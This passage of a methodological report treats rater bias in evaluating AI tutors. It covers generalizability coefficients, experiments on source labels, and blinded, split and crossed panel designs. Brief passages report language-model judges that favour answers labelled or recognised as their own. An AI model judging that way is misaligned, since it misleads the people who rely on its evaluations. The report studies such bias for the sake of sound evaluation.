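With thirty teachers, the squared correlation with blinded quality rises only from .48 to .57, because averaging over more teachers doesn't remove their shared admiration for Model A's maker. Even with unlimited raters and scenarios, when Eρ² reaches 1, the squared correlation can't exceed .20/.32 = .625. Adding raters makes the ranking look more dependable but doesn't correct errors that all the raters share.

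How much of a label effect raters share depends on the universe of raters. Suppose every teacher on the panel comes from one school district that has used Model A for two years and likes it. Adding more teachers from that district won't average out their shared preference. Recruiting from twenty districts that use different models can help, because much of the preference then varies between raters and starts to average out. Wider recruitment won't remove an opinion that nearly all teachers hold, such as trust in a well-known brand.

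### Which universe is the right one

One could argue that the blinded ratings are the artificial ones, because schools and learners will see the model's name when they use the tutor. Generalizability theory allows this argument because, as Brennan stresses, the investigator chooses the universe. If the universe consists of ratings made with the name in view, the models' reputations are part of their universe scores, so .76 is the correct coefficient and the effect of reputation is not a bias.

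This is the right universe when the reaction to the name is part of what the investigator wants to measure. A company that wants to predict which tutor a teacher will recommend to colleagues should show the names, because the recommendation will depend on them. A school that expects staff to resist an unfamiliar product might want to know how strong the resistance is.

A universe of raters who know the model is the wrong one for deciding which tutor teaches better. Raters' reactions to a name can't change what the tutor wrote. A school that offers Model B under the school's own brand will get Model B's tutoring without its reputation. Reputations can also change with a single news story, while the tutoring stays the same until someone changes the model or its instructions. And schools often consult a panel because they don't want to rely on reputation. If reputation affects the panel's ranking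 and the ranking then affects reputation, a well-known tutor can stay at the top without being any better.

Showing the model's name to the learner, unlike showing it to the raters, can change the tutoring itself, because a learner who trusts the tutor may try harder, answer its questions more fully and learn more. To include that effect, the organizers could tell the person playing the learner which model it is, but hide the name from the raters so that their opinions of the company don't affect the ratings.

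Investigators should choose the universe of generalization based on the decision the scores will support, and state it whenever they report the coefficient. For example, they can accurately report "Eρ² = .76 for ratings with the model's name displayed." They would need separate evidence that the names made no difference to say "The panel measures tutoring quality with a reliability of .76."

### High reliability as evidence against bias

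A high coefficient limits how large the private label effects can be, since they count as error, but it doesn't limit the shared ones. Raters who agree can therefore still be very biased if they share the same bias.

A bias that raters share can go undetected by all the usual checks. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, language-model raters reward length and human raters do not. The average language-model rating over four prompt wordings and three models had an Eρ² of .93. It correlated .88 with the average of three human raters, and its mean was almost identical to theirs. Only a regression that tested directly for an effect of length revealed the bias, which was about 0.23 points for roughly every ten extra words.

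Real raters can also agree while sharing a distortion. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026), a review, describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly on staff performance. But their scores clustered at the lenient end and showed a halo effect, meaning that a general impression of a nurse influenced the ratings of separate skills. The review warns that the study is old and that nursing homes differ from hospitals, but one example is enough to show that this can happen.

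Agreement is sometimes partly the result of choosing raters who agree. In the comparison of five models for orthodontic communication, one original rater's scores had almost no rank correlation with those of the other two. The research team concluded that this rater had understood the rubric differently, excluded the scores and recruited a replacement, who practiced on examples the team had already scored by consensus. The new rater's scores correlated .88 and .92 with the other two. The exclusion may well have been justified, and those ratings were blinded. But when raters know which model they are rating, the one who disagrees could be the only one not influenced by the models' reputations. In that case, removing that rater would raise the coefficient but make the ranking less accurate.

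Agreement between raters is better evidence against bias when only one of them could have been biased by the information. *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews* (Prasad, Udupa and colleagues, 2009) compared an interviewer's ratings of 18 patients with those of a second rater, who watched recordings edited to remove anything that revealed a patient's treatment. The intraclass correlation was .989, and the average ratings were 14.0 and 14.1. If knowing about the treatment had caused a large bias, the two sets of ratings should have differed. But this was a weak test, because 13 of the 18 interviews took place before treatment began, so the interviewer could have been looking for improvement in only five. Both ratings were also based on the same interview, so the interviewer's expectations could have affected both by influencing the questions.

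## Experiments on what raters do when told the source

The invented panel assumed label effects with variances of .12 and .03. Experiments on real people can show whether, and by how much, displaying a source changes ratings of the same work. No published experiment seems to have had expert judges score tutoring dialogues labeled with the models' names. The closest studies differ in who the raters are, what they rate, or what the label tells them.

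### One model under several names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, separately varied which model people used and which model they thought they were using. Each of 162 online workers in the US used one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Before using it, they saw a web page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, overstated the model for another third, and understated it for the rest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

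These were the average ratings before anyone had used a model:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The account of the procedure lists this first questionnaire before the web page, but the differences make sense only if participants saw the page first. On the intelligence scale, the variance among the three averages is about .11 after subtracting sampling error, which happens to be close to the invented .12. But these participants were rating what they expected of a model, whereas raters on a tutoring panel have a transcript to read.

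Participants then used the model to try to reproduce an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny acronyms. When they rated the model again, the gap between the overstated and understated groups had narrowed but not closed. The remaining gap is striking because nobody in the overstated group had used a top model and nobody in the understated group had used a bottom one, so on average people rated the weaker models higher. But answering the same questions beforehand may have helped the gap last, since people like to be consistent.

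The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of the work. GPT-5 scored each submission against a rubric, and using a model one tier higher raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the description from understated to accurate, or from accurate to overstated, raised it by 0.14, which was not significant. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the effect could be nearly as large as that of a whole tier. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for an effect on ratings than for the absence of an effect on performance.

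The descriptions did change how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an overstated description sent more messages, kept them shorter, and gave more orders. Their submissions were about twice as similar to the model's own wording. A person playing the learner in a tutoring panel might change the dialogue in the same way after seeing the model's name.

Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinions of a model varied with whether it had met their expectations, not with how well they themselves had performed. A change of one standard deviation in how well the model met expectations went with a change of about half a standard deviation in opinion. Both measures come from the same person's impression of the same session, so some correlation is expected.

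For a tutoring panel, the experiment is good evidence that a description of the model can shift people's ratings in a common direction. It is weaker evidence about names alone, because the web page also displayed ability scores. It can't show how people compare GPT with Claude, because no GPT model was falsely described as a Claude model, or vice versa. Teachers who score a transcript against a detailed rubric may rely less on reputation than online workers asked for an overall impression.

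### Labels on tutors and feedback

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, studied tutoring itself. Twenty-seven students on introductory programming courses each had two sessions by text chat, in which they explained in plain English what pieces of Python code did. They believed that one tutor was human and the other was an AI. In fact, the same researcher tutored every session, following a loose script. These are the median scores from the questionnaires after each session:

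| Measure | Maximum | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the student's autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | .08 |
| Student's feeling of competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | .80 |
| Connection with the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | .04 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | .05 |

None of the differences was significant after correction for testing four measures, which lowered the threshold to .0125. But with 27 students, an effect had to reach a correlation of about .48 to pass that threshold, and three of the four effects were between .34 and .40, so the study can't rule out a moderate preference for the human label. The competence score, perhaps the measure closest to whether the teaching worked, hardly differed between the labels.

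In interviews, eleven students doubted that an AI could care about or connect with them. Some also used the label to explain mistakes. When the "AI" accepted a wrong answer, one student attributed this to AI not remembering much, while another excused the "human" with "We humans make mistakes." Thirteen students said the two tutors were similar, and nine warned that their ratings might depend on which problems they had been given. Because each student had one session per label, their reaction to the label can't be separated from the difficulty of that session's problems.

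The researcher knew which role he or she was playing for the first ten students, then switched to a single account that hid it. Checks of the chat logs found no clear change in the tutoring. More importantly, the students, unlike a rating panel, were judging a tutor who had just helped them. They also reported writing more casually to the human and more explicitly to the AI, so the label may have changed the dialogues as well as the ratings.

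Teachers judging written feedback are closer to the raters on a tutoring panel. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025), 273 student teachers in Germany each read one of thirty feedback messages about a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. They had to guess whether an expert, a fellow student or a language model had written it. They guessed correctly for 46% of the peer messages, 40% of the expert ones and 36% of the AI ones, compared with 33% expected by chance.

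The student teachers rated AI feedback more favorably when they thought a person had written it. The study did not assign these beliefs, so the student teachers could instead have credited feedback to a person because they liked it. Their use of the feedback in revising the learning goal depended on its independently coded quality, not on who they thought had written it. As with the six models, beliefs about the source were associated more with opinions than with results.

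Randomly assigning labels shows whether the label itself changes ratings. Jacobsen and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025), who randomly labeled AI-written feedback as coming from a teacher or an AI. Teachers rated the messages labeled as AI less credible, less useful and less fair, and 73% preferred the message labeled as a teacher's. Among experiments on labels, this one has the raters and material most similar to those of a tutoring panel. It shows that labels can influence even people who teach professionally. However, it tested a choice between a teacher and an AI, which raters wouldn't face on a panel comparing five AI tutors.

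Another approach is to ask the same people twice. According to Vu and colleagues, Nazaretsky and colleagues (2026) had students evaluate real feedback from humans and AI before and after revealing the source. Ratings of the AI feedback fell, especially for genuineness. Differences between readers can't explain the fall, because the same students rated the same text both times. But raters in this design can see what has changed, and some may adjust their ratings because they think the researchers expect it.

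*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) uses the same approach with four texts per reader. After the first ratings, readers were told what percentage of the text an AI had supposedly written or edited, and they answered the same five questions again. Four changes in ratings per reader would help separate a general dislike of AI writing from a reaction to one particular text.

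People don't always favor feedback labeled as human. Vu and colleagues cite work by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people trusted a feedback provider more when they thought it was an AI, particularly for its expertise, and a study by Abendschein and colleagues that found the opposite. They also describe an experiment by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students discounted praise from a "computer" because they assumed it praised everyone. An AI label might therefore lower ratings more for a tutor that encourages the learner a lot than for one that mostly asks questions.

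### Human-or-AI labels on other texts

Three experiments outside education used larger samples or tighter controls. In Haverals and Martin (2026), *The Human-Authorship Halo*, 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short anecdote in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. They chose the passage that better matched a named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels reversed.

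People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% with reversed labels. The study measures bias as the difference between the last two figures, which is 13.7 percentage points. Thirteen AI judges had a bias of 34.3 points on the same task. The published margins of error are about as wide as they would be for 2,780 independent choices, but each person made five choices, so the margins are probably somewhat too narrow. A bias this large would be hard to explain by that alone.

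Some of the bias may come from Queneau's fame, because the label named him as the human author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment using only AI judges, with plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels, and found a similar bias. For human judges, the effect of Queneau's name has not been separated from the effect of being told that a human wrote the passage.

Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, found a smaller effect. They showed 846 people pairs of answers to popular questions, such as why bugs fly into lights. One answer came from a person and the other from one of four language models. People chose the human answer 29% of the time when they didn't know the source and 33% when they did. The closest comparison for this change of about 4 points is the 7.5-point difference between no labels and true labels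 in the literary experiment, because the 13.7-point difference was between true and false labels.

The evidence for the smaller effect is also weaker than its significance level suggests. Parshakov and colleagues grouped their standard errors by gender, which gives too few groups for that method to be reliable, rather than by person, even though most people made several choices. A simple comparison of the two percentages, treating every choice as independent, gives a p-value of about .02, and accounting for repeated choices would raise it.

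Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, recorded where people looked as well as what they thought. Forty people without medical training each rated their trust in twelve answers to health questions on a five-point scale. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o had written the others. Each answer had a human or an AI label, which could be true or false, and nobody saw the same answer under both. The averages were:

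| Actual source | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label added 0.11 points to the professionals' answers and 0.14 to GPT-4o's. The actual source made a larger difference, as GPT-4o's answers scored 0.25 points higher than the professionals' under the human label and 0.22 higher under the AI label. With true labels, GPT-4o's lead is only 0.11 points (3.78 − 3.67). True labels therefore cut the difference between the two sources roughly in half, as in one of the patterns worked out for the invented panel. The variance between them would fall to about a quarter of its size.

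Readers looked more often at the label when it was "human" and more often at the answer when the label was "AI", so a label may change how carefully people read. On a tutoring panel, a trusted name might lead a rater to skim a transcript and miss a mistake, which would be a different problem from raising the score by half a point because of the name.

People don't always believe a source label, even a clear one. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, some participants who saw a human label suspected that an AI had written the comments because they were so polished. Others who saw an AI label suspected a human because of typos or emotional language. Raters who don't believe a label will react to it less, so the average effect in an experiment can understate the effect on raters who do believe it.

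### Why a model's name is a different kind of label

An AI label would apply to all five tutors in the invented panel, so a uniform reaction to it would not affect their ranking. The ranking could change if people reacted differently to the names of Model A and Model B, but an experiment with a single AI label can't measure that. The question-answering experiment used AI answers from four models, but the published regression has no term for whether disclosure affected the four differently.

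Many reasons for distrusting AI apply equally to every model. The students who doubted that their tutor could care about them would presumably have doubted the same of any model. Opinions about particular models are more likely to concern how new the model is, which company made it, or whether it recently gave a teacher a wrong answer.

Disclosing that a text comes from an AI could lower a reliability coefficient, while disclosing which AI it comes from could raise it. In the literary, question-answering and health experiments, the AI texts did at least as well as the human ones before true labels counted against them, so disclosure reduced any lead they had. Model names are more likely to favor the better product, because strong models tend to have strong reputations. In the experiment with six models, a more impressive description raised people's ratings. If everyone had seen a true description,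 the strong models would probably have gained and the weak ones lost, which would have widened the differences between them.

The size of a human-or-AI label effect is thus a poor estimate of σ²(label) for a tutoring panel. These experiments are more useful as evidence that people, including teachers, will judge the same text differently when a few words about its source change. Any claim that raters can ignore a displayed name therefore needs evidence.

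### Principals rating teachers they know

Researchers have measured the reliability of classroom observation when some raters know whom they are rating. In *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, Ho and Kane (2013) asked 129 principals and fellow teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida, to score videos of lessons by 67 volunteer teachers. Each observer gave 24 scores on a four-point scale. Some of the administrators scored teachers from their own schools.

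These administrators rated their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than fellow teachers did. About half of the larger gap comes from being an administrator and the rest from knowing the teacher. Observers rarely used the top or bottom category, so a gap of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to moving one rating in ten from the second category to the third. Administrators ranked their own teachers in much the same order as outsiders did.

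Like a rater's severity, this small bonus affects a ranking only if some teachers get scores from their own principal and others from an outsider. Ho and Kane found a similar shift when teachers chose which lessons to submit. Average scores rose, but the ranking stayed much the same.

According to the MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), a summary of the same research, administrators also saw bigger differences between their own teachers than outsiders did, which made the administrators' scores more reliable. Administrators may be better at interpreting a short video because they have watched these teachers all year. Or they may be partly scoring the teacher's standing in the school instead of the lesson. Either would spread the scores out in roughly the same order, so we can't tell from the higher reliability which is right.

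Other evidence gives some support to the less flattering explanation. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (2016) concludes that outside observers' ratings are more valid than school administrators'. *Classroom Observations*, an article from the American Institutes for Research, quotes a finding that outsiders' ratings better predicted teachers' "value-added" scores the next year, which estimate how much a teacher raises students' test results. If both findings hold in the same schools, principals' ratings are more reliable but less accurate, as in the invented panel with names. However, the findings come from different studies, and a principal may notice good teaching that doesn't show up in test results.

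Ho and Kane also found that observers who had a good or bad opinion of a teacher after the first several videos tended to keep it. They didn't need to know the teacher beforehand, because anyone watching the videos can see that two lessons have the same teacher.

The MET project reports that a second observer raised reliability significantly more than a second lesson scored by the same observer. Lingering impressions would help explain this, but ordinary differences of opinion between observers would produce the same pattern. In the invented panel, if one rater scores ten dialogues per model, Eρ² is .48 when the rater judges each dialogue afresh and .40 when first impressions linger to the extent assumed earlier. If ten raters each take one scenario and score all five models' dialogues in it, Eρ² is .62 in both cases, because no rater sees the same model twice.

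The study is the closest to the present question in one respect, because it compares informed and uninformed raters on how well they distinguish the people they are rating. However, it was not an experiment on names. It did not randomly assign which teachers each principal knew, and a principal's knowledge of a colleague is far richer than a teacher's opinion of a language model.

### Medical assessors who know the treatment

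Medical trials provide the best comparisons of experts who know the source with experts who don't. In some, two assessors judge the same patients' outcomes, and only one knows which treatment each patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required some judgment, such as how well a patient was functioning. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36%, measured as an odds ratio (95% interval 4% to 57%).

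The same group's 2013 review covered outcomes measured on scales, which are more like tutoring ratings. In 16 trials, the informed assessors estimated a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.40. A single rating in the invented panel has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a bias of that size would be about 0.3 points. This is well below the roughly 0.9-point difference required for significance with that panel, but as large as Model A's lead over Model B in the earlier example.

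The 2012 review also found that this bias could occur even when the two kinds of assessor had a high rate of agreement, because misjudging a few patients was enough to cause it. This is direct evidence that agreement does not show that experts have ignored what they know.

Most people involved in a medical trial hope that the new treatment works, so any bias in an assessor's ratings will usually favor it. Independent teachers comparing five commercial AI tutors may have no shared favorite. The medical results would be a better guide to a panel in which a developer's staff rate its model against competitors and can see the names.

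### Which effects the studies can detect

Most of the experiments measured only reactions that raters share, and not private reactions or lingering impressions:

| Study | Shared reaction | Private reaction | Lingering impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Yes, within a family of models | No, each person used one model | Partly, over one session |
| Vu and colleagues | Only if large | No, one session per label | No |
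| Jacobsen and colleagues | No, beliefs not assigned | No | No |
| Haverals and Martin | Yes, human against AI | Not reported | No |
| Parshakov and colleagues | Yes, human against AI | Not reported | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, human against AI | Not reported | No |
| Ho and Kane | Partly, by comparison with outsiders | Partly, by comparison with outsiders | Yes |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Yes, for or against a treatment | No | No |

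The three entries are marked "not reported" more because of how the data were analyzed than how the experiments were designed. In the health experiment, for example, each person rated answers under both labels, so the data could show whether some people reacted more strongly than others. The published averages can't show this, because an average effect of 0.13 points could mean that everyone added 0.13 for a human label, or that a few people added a whole point and the rest added nothing.

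If a principal rates a teacher higher than outsiders do, Ho and Kane's comparison can't distinguish the principal's own opinion from one that the whole school shares.

None of these studies reports variance components for the same work both with and without the source displayed. The closest is *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), an experiment in which 380 people rated articles without knowing whether the writers had used AI, and another 406 rated articles with that information. Each article received an average of five to six ratings per condition. Disclosure lowered the average rating and widened the differences between raters, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a later study of research summaries.

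Wider differences between raters suggest that at least part of disclosure's effect varies from rater to rater. But the spread of ratings for one article combines each rater's general severity, opinion of AI help and inconsistency, and only some of these would affect a ranking of the articles. Disclosure may also have changed how far apart the articles' average ratings were. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², depends on both kinds of spread, so wider disagreement alone doesn't show that it fell.

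## Study designs that separate the model's name from its tutoring

The organizers of a tutoring panel can keep the models' names from influencing the ratings, measure how much the names change the ratings, or separate the name's effect on a rating from the dialogue's effect. Each aim needs a more complex design than the one before.

### Hide every name

In the simplest design, which the invented panel uses, raters don't see the models' names. If the blinding works, the panel's Eρ² of .69 describes how reliably the panel ranks the models' tutoring. A school that only wants the best tutor doesn't need to know how much the names would have affected the ratings.

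### Show the names to half the raters

Suppose six raters read the same fifty dialogues, and three of them, chosen at random, see the models' names. In this *split panel*, the difference between the average ratings a model gets from the two groups estimates the effect of its name. Dialogues that happened to go well or badly for the model cancel out because both groups read them.

In the earlier example, names added about half a point to Model A and took half a point from Model B, so A's lead over B should be about a point larger in the named group. With three raters per group, the standard error of that change is 0.52 points, so a one-point effect is just short of significance. Nine raters per group would lower the standard error to 0.30, while tripling the scenarios would lower it only to 0.44. The design is poor at detecting a uniform shift. If names add 0.3 points to every tutor, chance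 differences in rater severity between the two groups will probably hide it.

Each rater should stay in one condition. Haverals and Martin did this in their literary experiment so that participants wouldn't notice that the labels varied. Their blinded group saw no mention of AI in the task. To cover thirty styles without tiring anyone, they divided each condition into six groups that judged five styles each. A tutoring panel could divide its scenarios in the same way.

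### The correlation between blinded and named scores

Every model in a split panel has two universe scores, one for ratings without names and one for ratings with them. Multivariate generalizability theory treats blinding as a fixed facet with two levels. It estimates the usual variance components at each level, and also the covariance between levels for effects that both share. The correlation between the two universe scores is

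ρ = σ(blinded, named) / √(σ²(blinded) × σ²(named))

where every term refers to the models' universe scores. In the running example, the label effects are unrelated to quality, so the covariance is just the variance in quality, .20:

ρ = .20 / √(.20 × .32) = .79

The square of this correlation times the unblinded Eρ² is .625 × .765 = .48, which matches the squared correlation found earlier between the named panel's averages and the blinded universe scores. Adding raters would raise Eρ² but not ρ.

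Correlating the two groups' average ratings of the five models would give only about .65, because rater error weakens the correlation. Even if the names had no effect, the correlation would be about .78. Having both groups rate the same dialogues raises the correlation, but by a smaller amount. If Model B's dialogue in scenario 7 went badly by chance, both groups would rate it low, so the analysis has to subtract this shared chance variation from the covariance.

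An analyst whose software reports only variances can still find the covariance. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, show how, using tests that students took before and after a teaching program. They add the two scores, estimate the variance component of the sum, subtract the two separate components and halve the result. Here that gives (.92 − .20 − .32)/2 = .20. The variance of the difference between the two scores is also useful:

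.20 + .32 − 2 × .20 = .12

This is the variance of the shared label effects, which nobody could recover from the named ratings alone.

Studies should report the correlation alongside both variances. If names halve every true difference between the models, the correlation is 1, even though the universe-score variance falls from .20 to .05. If names reverse the differences, the correlation is −1.

The study of Chinese writing, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, uses a design that a split panel could copy. Human and AI raters are the two levels of a fixed facet, each level has its own raters, and both groups score the same learners on the same tasks. The study also reports how learners' universe scores covary between two kinds of writing, stories and emails. For human raters, the variances were .286 for stories and .504 for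 emails, and the covariance was .302, which gives a correlation of .80. For AI raters' scores on delivery, one aspect of the writing, the same calculation gives 1.04. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but this estimate can because the variances and covariance are themselves estimated from only thirty learners.

With only five models, the estimate is far less precise. Even if we knew their universe scores exactly, a correlation of .79 would have a 95% interval from about −.3 to .99 as an estimate for models in general. For a small panel of models, the change in each model's average is more informative than the correlation.

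### Give each dialogue several names

In a split panel, Model A's name appears only on Model A's dialogues. In a *crossed panel*, Model A's name also appears on other models' dialogues, and other models' names appear on Model A's. No rater should read the same dialogue twice, so different groups of raters see each dialogue under different names.

For four models, a four-by-four Latin square gives every dialogue each name once and every group each name once. The next table uses Models A, B, C and E in one scenario. Models A, B and C tutor equally well (4.0) and Model E is a point worse. The name "A" adds half a point, "B" subtracts half a point, and the others have no effect. Each cell shows the displayed name and the expected rating, leaving out rater severity and chance:

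| Raters | Model A's dialogue | Model B's dialogue | Model C's dialogue | Model E's dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | "A", 4.5 | "B", 3.5 | "C", 4.0 | "E", 3.0 |
| Group 2 | "B", 3.5 | "C", 4.0 | "E", 4.0 | "A", 3.5 |
| Group 3 | "C", 4.0 | "E", 4.0 | "A", 4.5 | "B", 2.5 |
| Group 4 | "E", 4.0 | "A", 4.5 | "B", 3.5 | "C", 3.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

An ordinary panel that sees the models' names would consist only of Group 1, which rates Model A one point above Model B. The column averages show that the two models tutor equally well. Averaging by displayed name instead gives 4.25 for "A" and 3.25 for "B", so the entire one-point difference comes from the names.

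The groups should take turns with the rows. In one scenario, Group 1 sees only true names and the others see only false ones, so if Group 1 gives higher ratings, its raters may be lenient or true names may be more convincing. If the groups move down a row in each new scenario, then after eight scenarios every rater has seen every model under every name twice. The panel can then estimate:

- the effect of each name, whichever model wrote the dialogue
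- the quality of each model, averaged over the names
- whether a name helps some models' dialogues more than others
- how much raters differ in their reactions to a name, separately from their opinions of a model's teaching

With three raters per group and eight scenarios, the crossed panel gives a standard error of about .15 points for the difference between the effects of "A" and "B". A split panel with the same twelve raters and 384 ratings would have a standard error of .39. The crossed panel is more precise because rater severity, dialogue quality and each rater's teaching preferences cancel when we compare two names.

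The crossed panel can't show which part of a model's reputation affects ratings. Raters may react to the company, the model's age or last month's news, and the design can't separate these because they all come with the name. Crossing also changes what raters learn about a name during the study. In an ordinary panel, a rater who reads several poor dialogues under one name learns something true about that model. In a crossed panel, each name covers a mixture of tutors, so these impressions don't build up as they normally would. The split panel is therefore a better guide to how raters respond to true names, though the crossed panel is more useful for explaining their response.

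The square compares names only with each other. A fifth group that saw no names would show whether "A" raises ratings or "B" lowers them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used unlabeled ratings this way in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten language models judged sets of story elements labeled as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and either label could be true or false. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection. Compared with the unlabeled scores, "own" raised ratings and "another" lowered them. Each judge scored the same set under both labels, which works for a model that keeps no memory between runs but not for a teacher, who would remember the set.

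### Consent and debriefing

Raters can't give fully informed consent to a study that shows them false names. They can agree to do the task, to have their ratings used, and to learn some details only at the end. An ethics board should approve the plan first, as Princeton's did for Haverals and Martin's reversed labels. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no workable alternative exists. A split panel deceives nobody, so organizers should use one if they only need the total effect of true names.

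The same code requires researchers to explain the deception no later than the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data. On a tutoring panel, the explanation should list the true source of every dialogue, because a teacher who has read Model E's tutoring under Model A's name might otherwise advise a school against Model A. Delaying the explanation until all the raters have finished is sensible, in case they talk to each other.

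Researchers also need to explain cover stories to participants. Vu and colleagues told students that they had slowed the AI tutor's replies to give students time to think, but a person was typing the replies. Warning raters at the start that some names may be false would be more honest, but raters who doubt every name would probably react less to all of them.

### When hiding the name doesn't hide the model

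A rater may recognize a model from the length of its replies, its formatting or a recurring phrase. If this happens often in a split panel, the group that isn't shown the names also knows the source, so the two groups' ratings agree and the study misses the names' effect on ratings.

A computer can identify the source of a text very reliably. In *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of how people and models judge descriptions of emotion, a simple word-based classifier identified which of seven systems had written a text 99.5% of the time. A teacher reading fifty dialogues will do much worse, but even removing all differences in style might not hide a model's identity. Chae and colleagues tested ten models that wrote nothing and only picked 20 items from a list of 200, yet a classifier identified which model had made the selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A tutor's choices,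 such as whether it asks a question before explaining, could also reveal which model it is.

Hiding models' names may do little to reduce bias, as a study of AI judges suggests. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank eight answers, including their own, to each of 200 medical questions. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. Most of the preference evidently came from something in the answers, perhaps their style or reasoning. This is evidence about AI judges only. Teachers have no answers of their own in the ranking, and may know a model's reputation without recognizing its writing.

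Editing the transcripts to make them look alike can distort the ratings, because style is part of good tutoring. The system instruction in the vowel-counting scenario asks for brief, encouraging replies, so cutting every reply to the same length would help a tutor that rambles, and removing encouragement would hurt one that followed the instruction. *Style over Substance* makes a similar point about statistical corrections for style, which may remove real signs of quality. A reasonable compromise is to remove only what a learner wouldn't miss, such as a model's mentions of its own name, and then test how well the blinding works.

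### Asking raters to guess

After their last rating, raters can try to guess which model produced each dialogue, as the orthodontists who rated coded answers did. In tutoring research, *PEARL* (2026) uses a similar test for another purpose. Its evaluators try to tell a real student's reply from a simulated one, and they would be right 50% of the time by chance.

Medical researchers summarize such guesses with a blinding index, although according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most trials don't measure the quality of blinding at all. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three indices, of which only the James index handles more than two sources well. In a simplified form, it is

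index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (W − C)/C] / 2

where D is the share of "don't know" answers, W is the share of actual guesses that are wrong, and C is the share that would be wrong by chance. The index is 0 if every guess is right, .5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if nobody ventures a guess.

Suppose raters guess which of five models produced each dialogue, and 35% of their guesses are right, compared with 20% by chance. If they guess for every dialogue, W is .65 and C is .80, which gives an index of .41. If they answer "don't know" for 30% of the dialogues and are still right on 35% of the rest, the index rises to .58. A common rule of thumb counts anything above .5 as successful blinding, so the "don't know" answers would make the blinding count as successful even though the guesses are just as accurate.

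One of the real trials in the comparison shows the same problem. Cardiologists tried to tell whether an AI or a sonographer had made the first reading of a heart scan. They answered "don't know" 43% of the time, which helped produce a reassuring James index of .68. When they guessed, they were right 57% of the time, somewhat above the 50% expected by chance. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise against relying on cutoffs.

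Raters can guess the model correctly without recognizing it. Those who think a dialogue is excellent may guess the model with the best reputation, and they will often be right if the reputation is deserved. Wrong guesses can also bias the ratings. If all three raters mistake Model C for Model A, the index will indicate successful blinding even though C benefits from A's reputation. A full table of guesses, with the rating each dialogue received, would reveal this.

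### What blinded tutoring studies report

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid the tutors' names and also didn't tell the raters that AI was involved. Thirty-five people with teaching experience compared human tutors with MWPTutor, an older system based on GPT-4, in 210 pairs of short mathematics dialogues. Five of them judged each pair, and the left–right order was random. The raters scored the AI tutor significantly better on conciseness, empathy and scaffolding, but not on engagement.

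The researchers did not ask the raters whether they suspected an AI. The human tutors' messages contained typos and missing punctuation, which the researchers suggest may have made them look less engaging. These errors may also have shown which tutor was human. Without the raters' guesses about this, nobody can separate a reaction to careless writing from a reaction to the belief that a human wrote it.

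The study reports agreement only as Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected index for several raters, which ranged from .11 to .25. Its significance tests treat the 210 pairs as the sample and don't account for each rater having judged thirty of them. The study also publishes every rater's totals, so the tests can be redone with the raters as the sample. The t-values then fall from 3.7 to 2.8 for conciseness, from 3.4 to 3.2 for empathy and from 3.2 to 2.6 for scaffolding, and all three results remain significant by smaller margins. The totals also show that 23 of the 35 raters (66%) preferred the AI tutor on empathy more often than not. The abstract puts this figure at 80%, which includes five raters who were evenly split.

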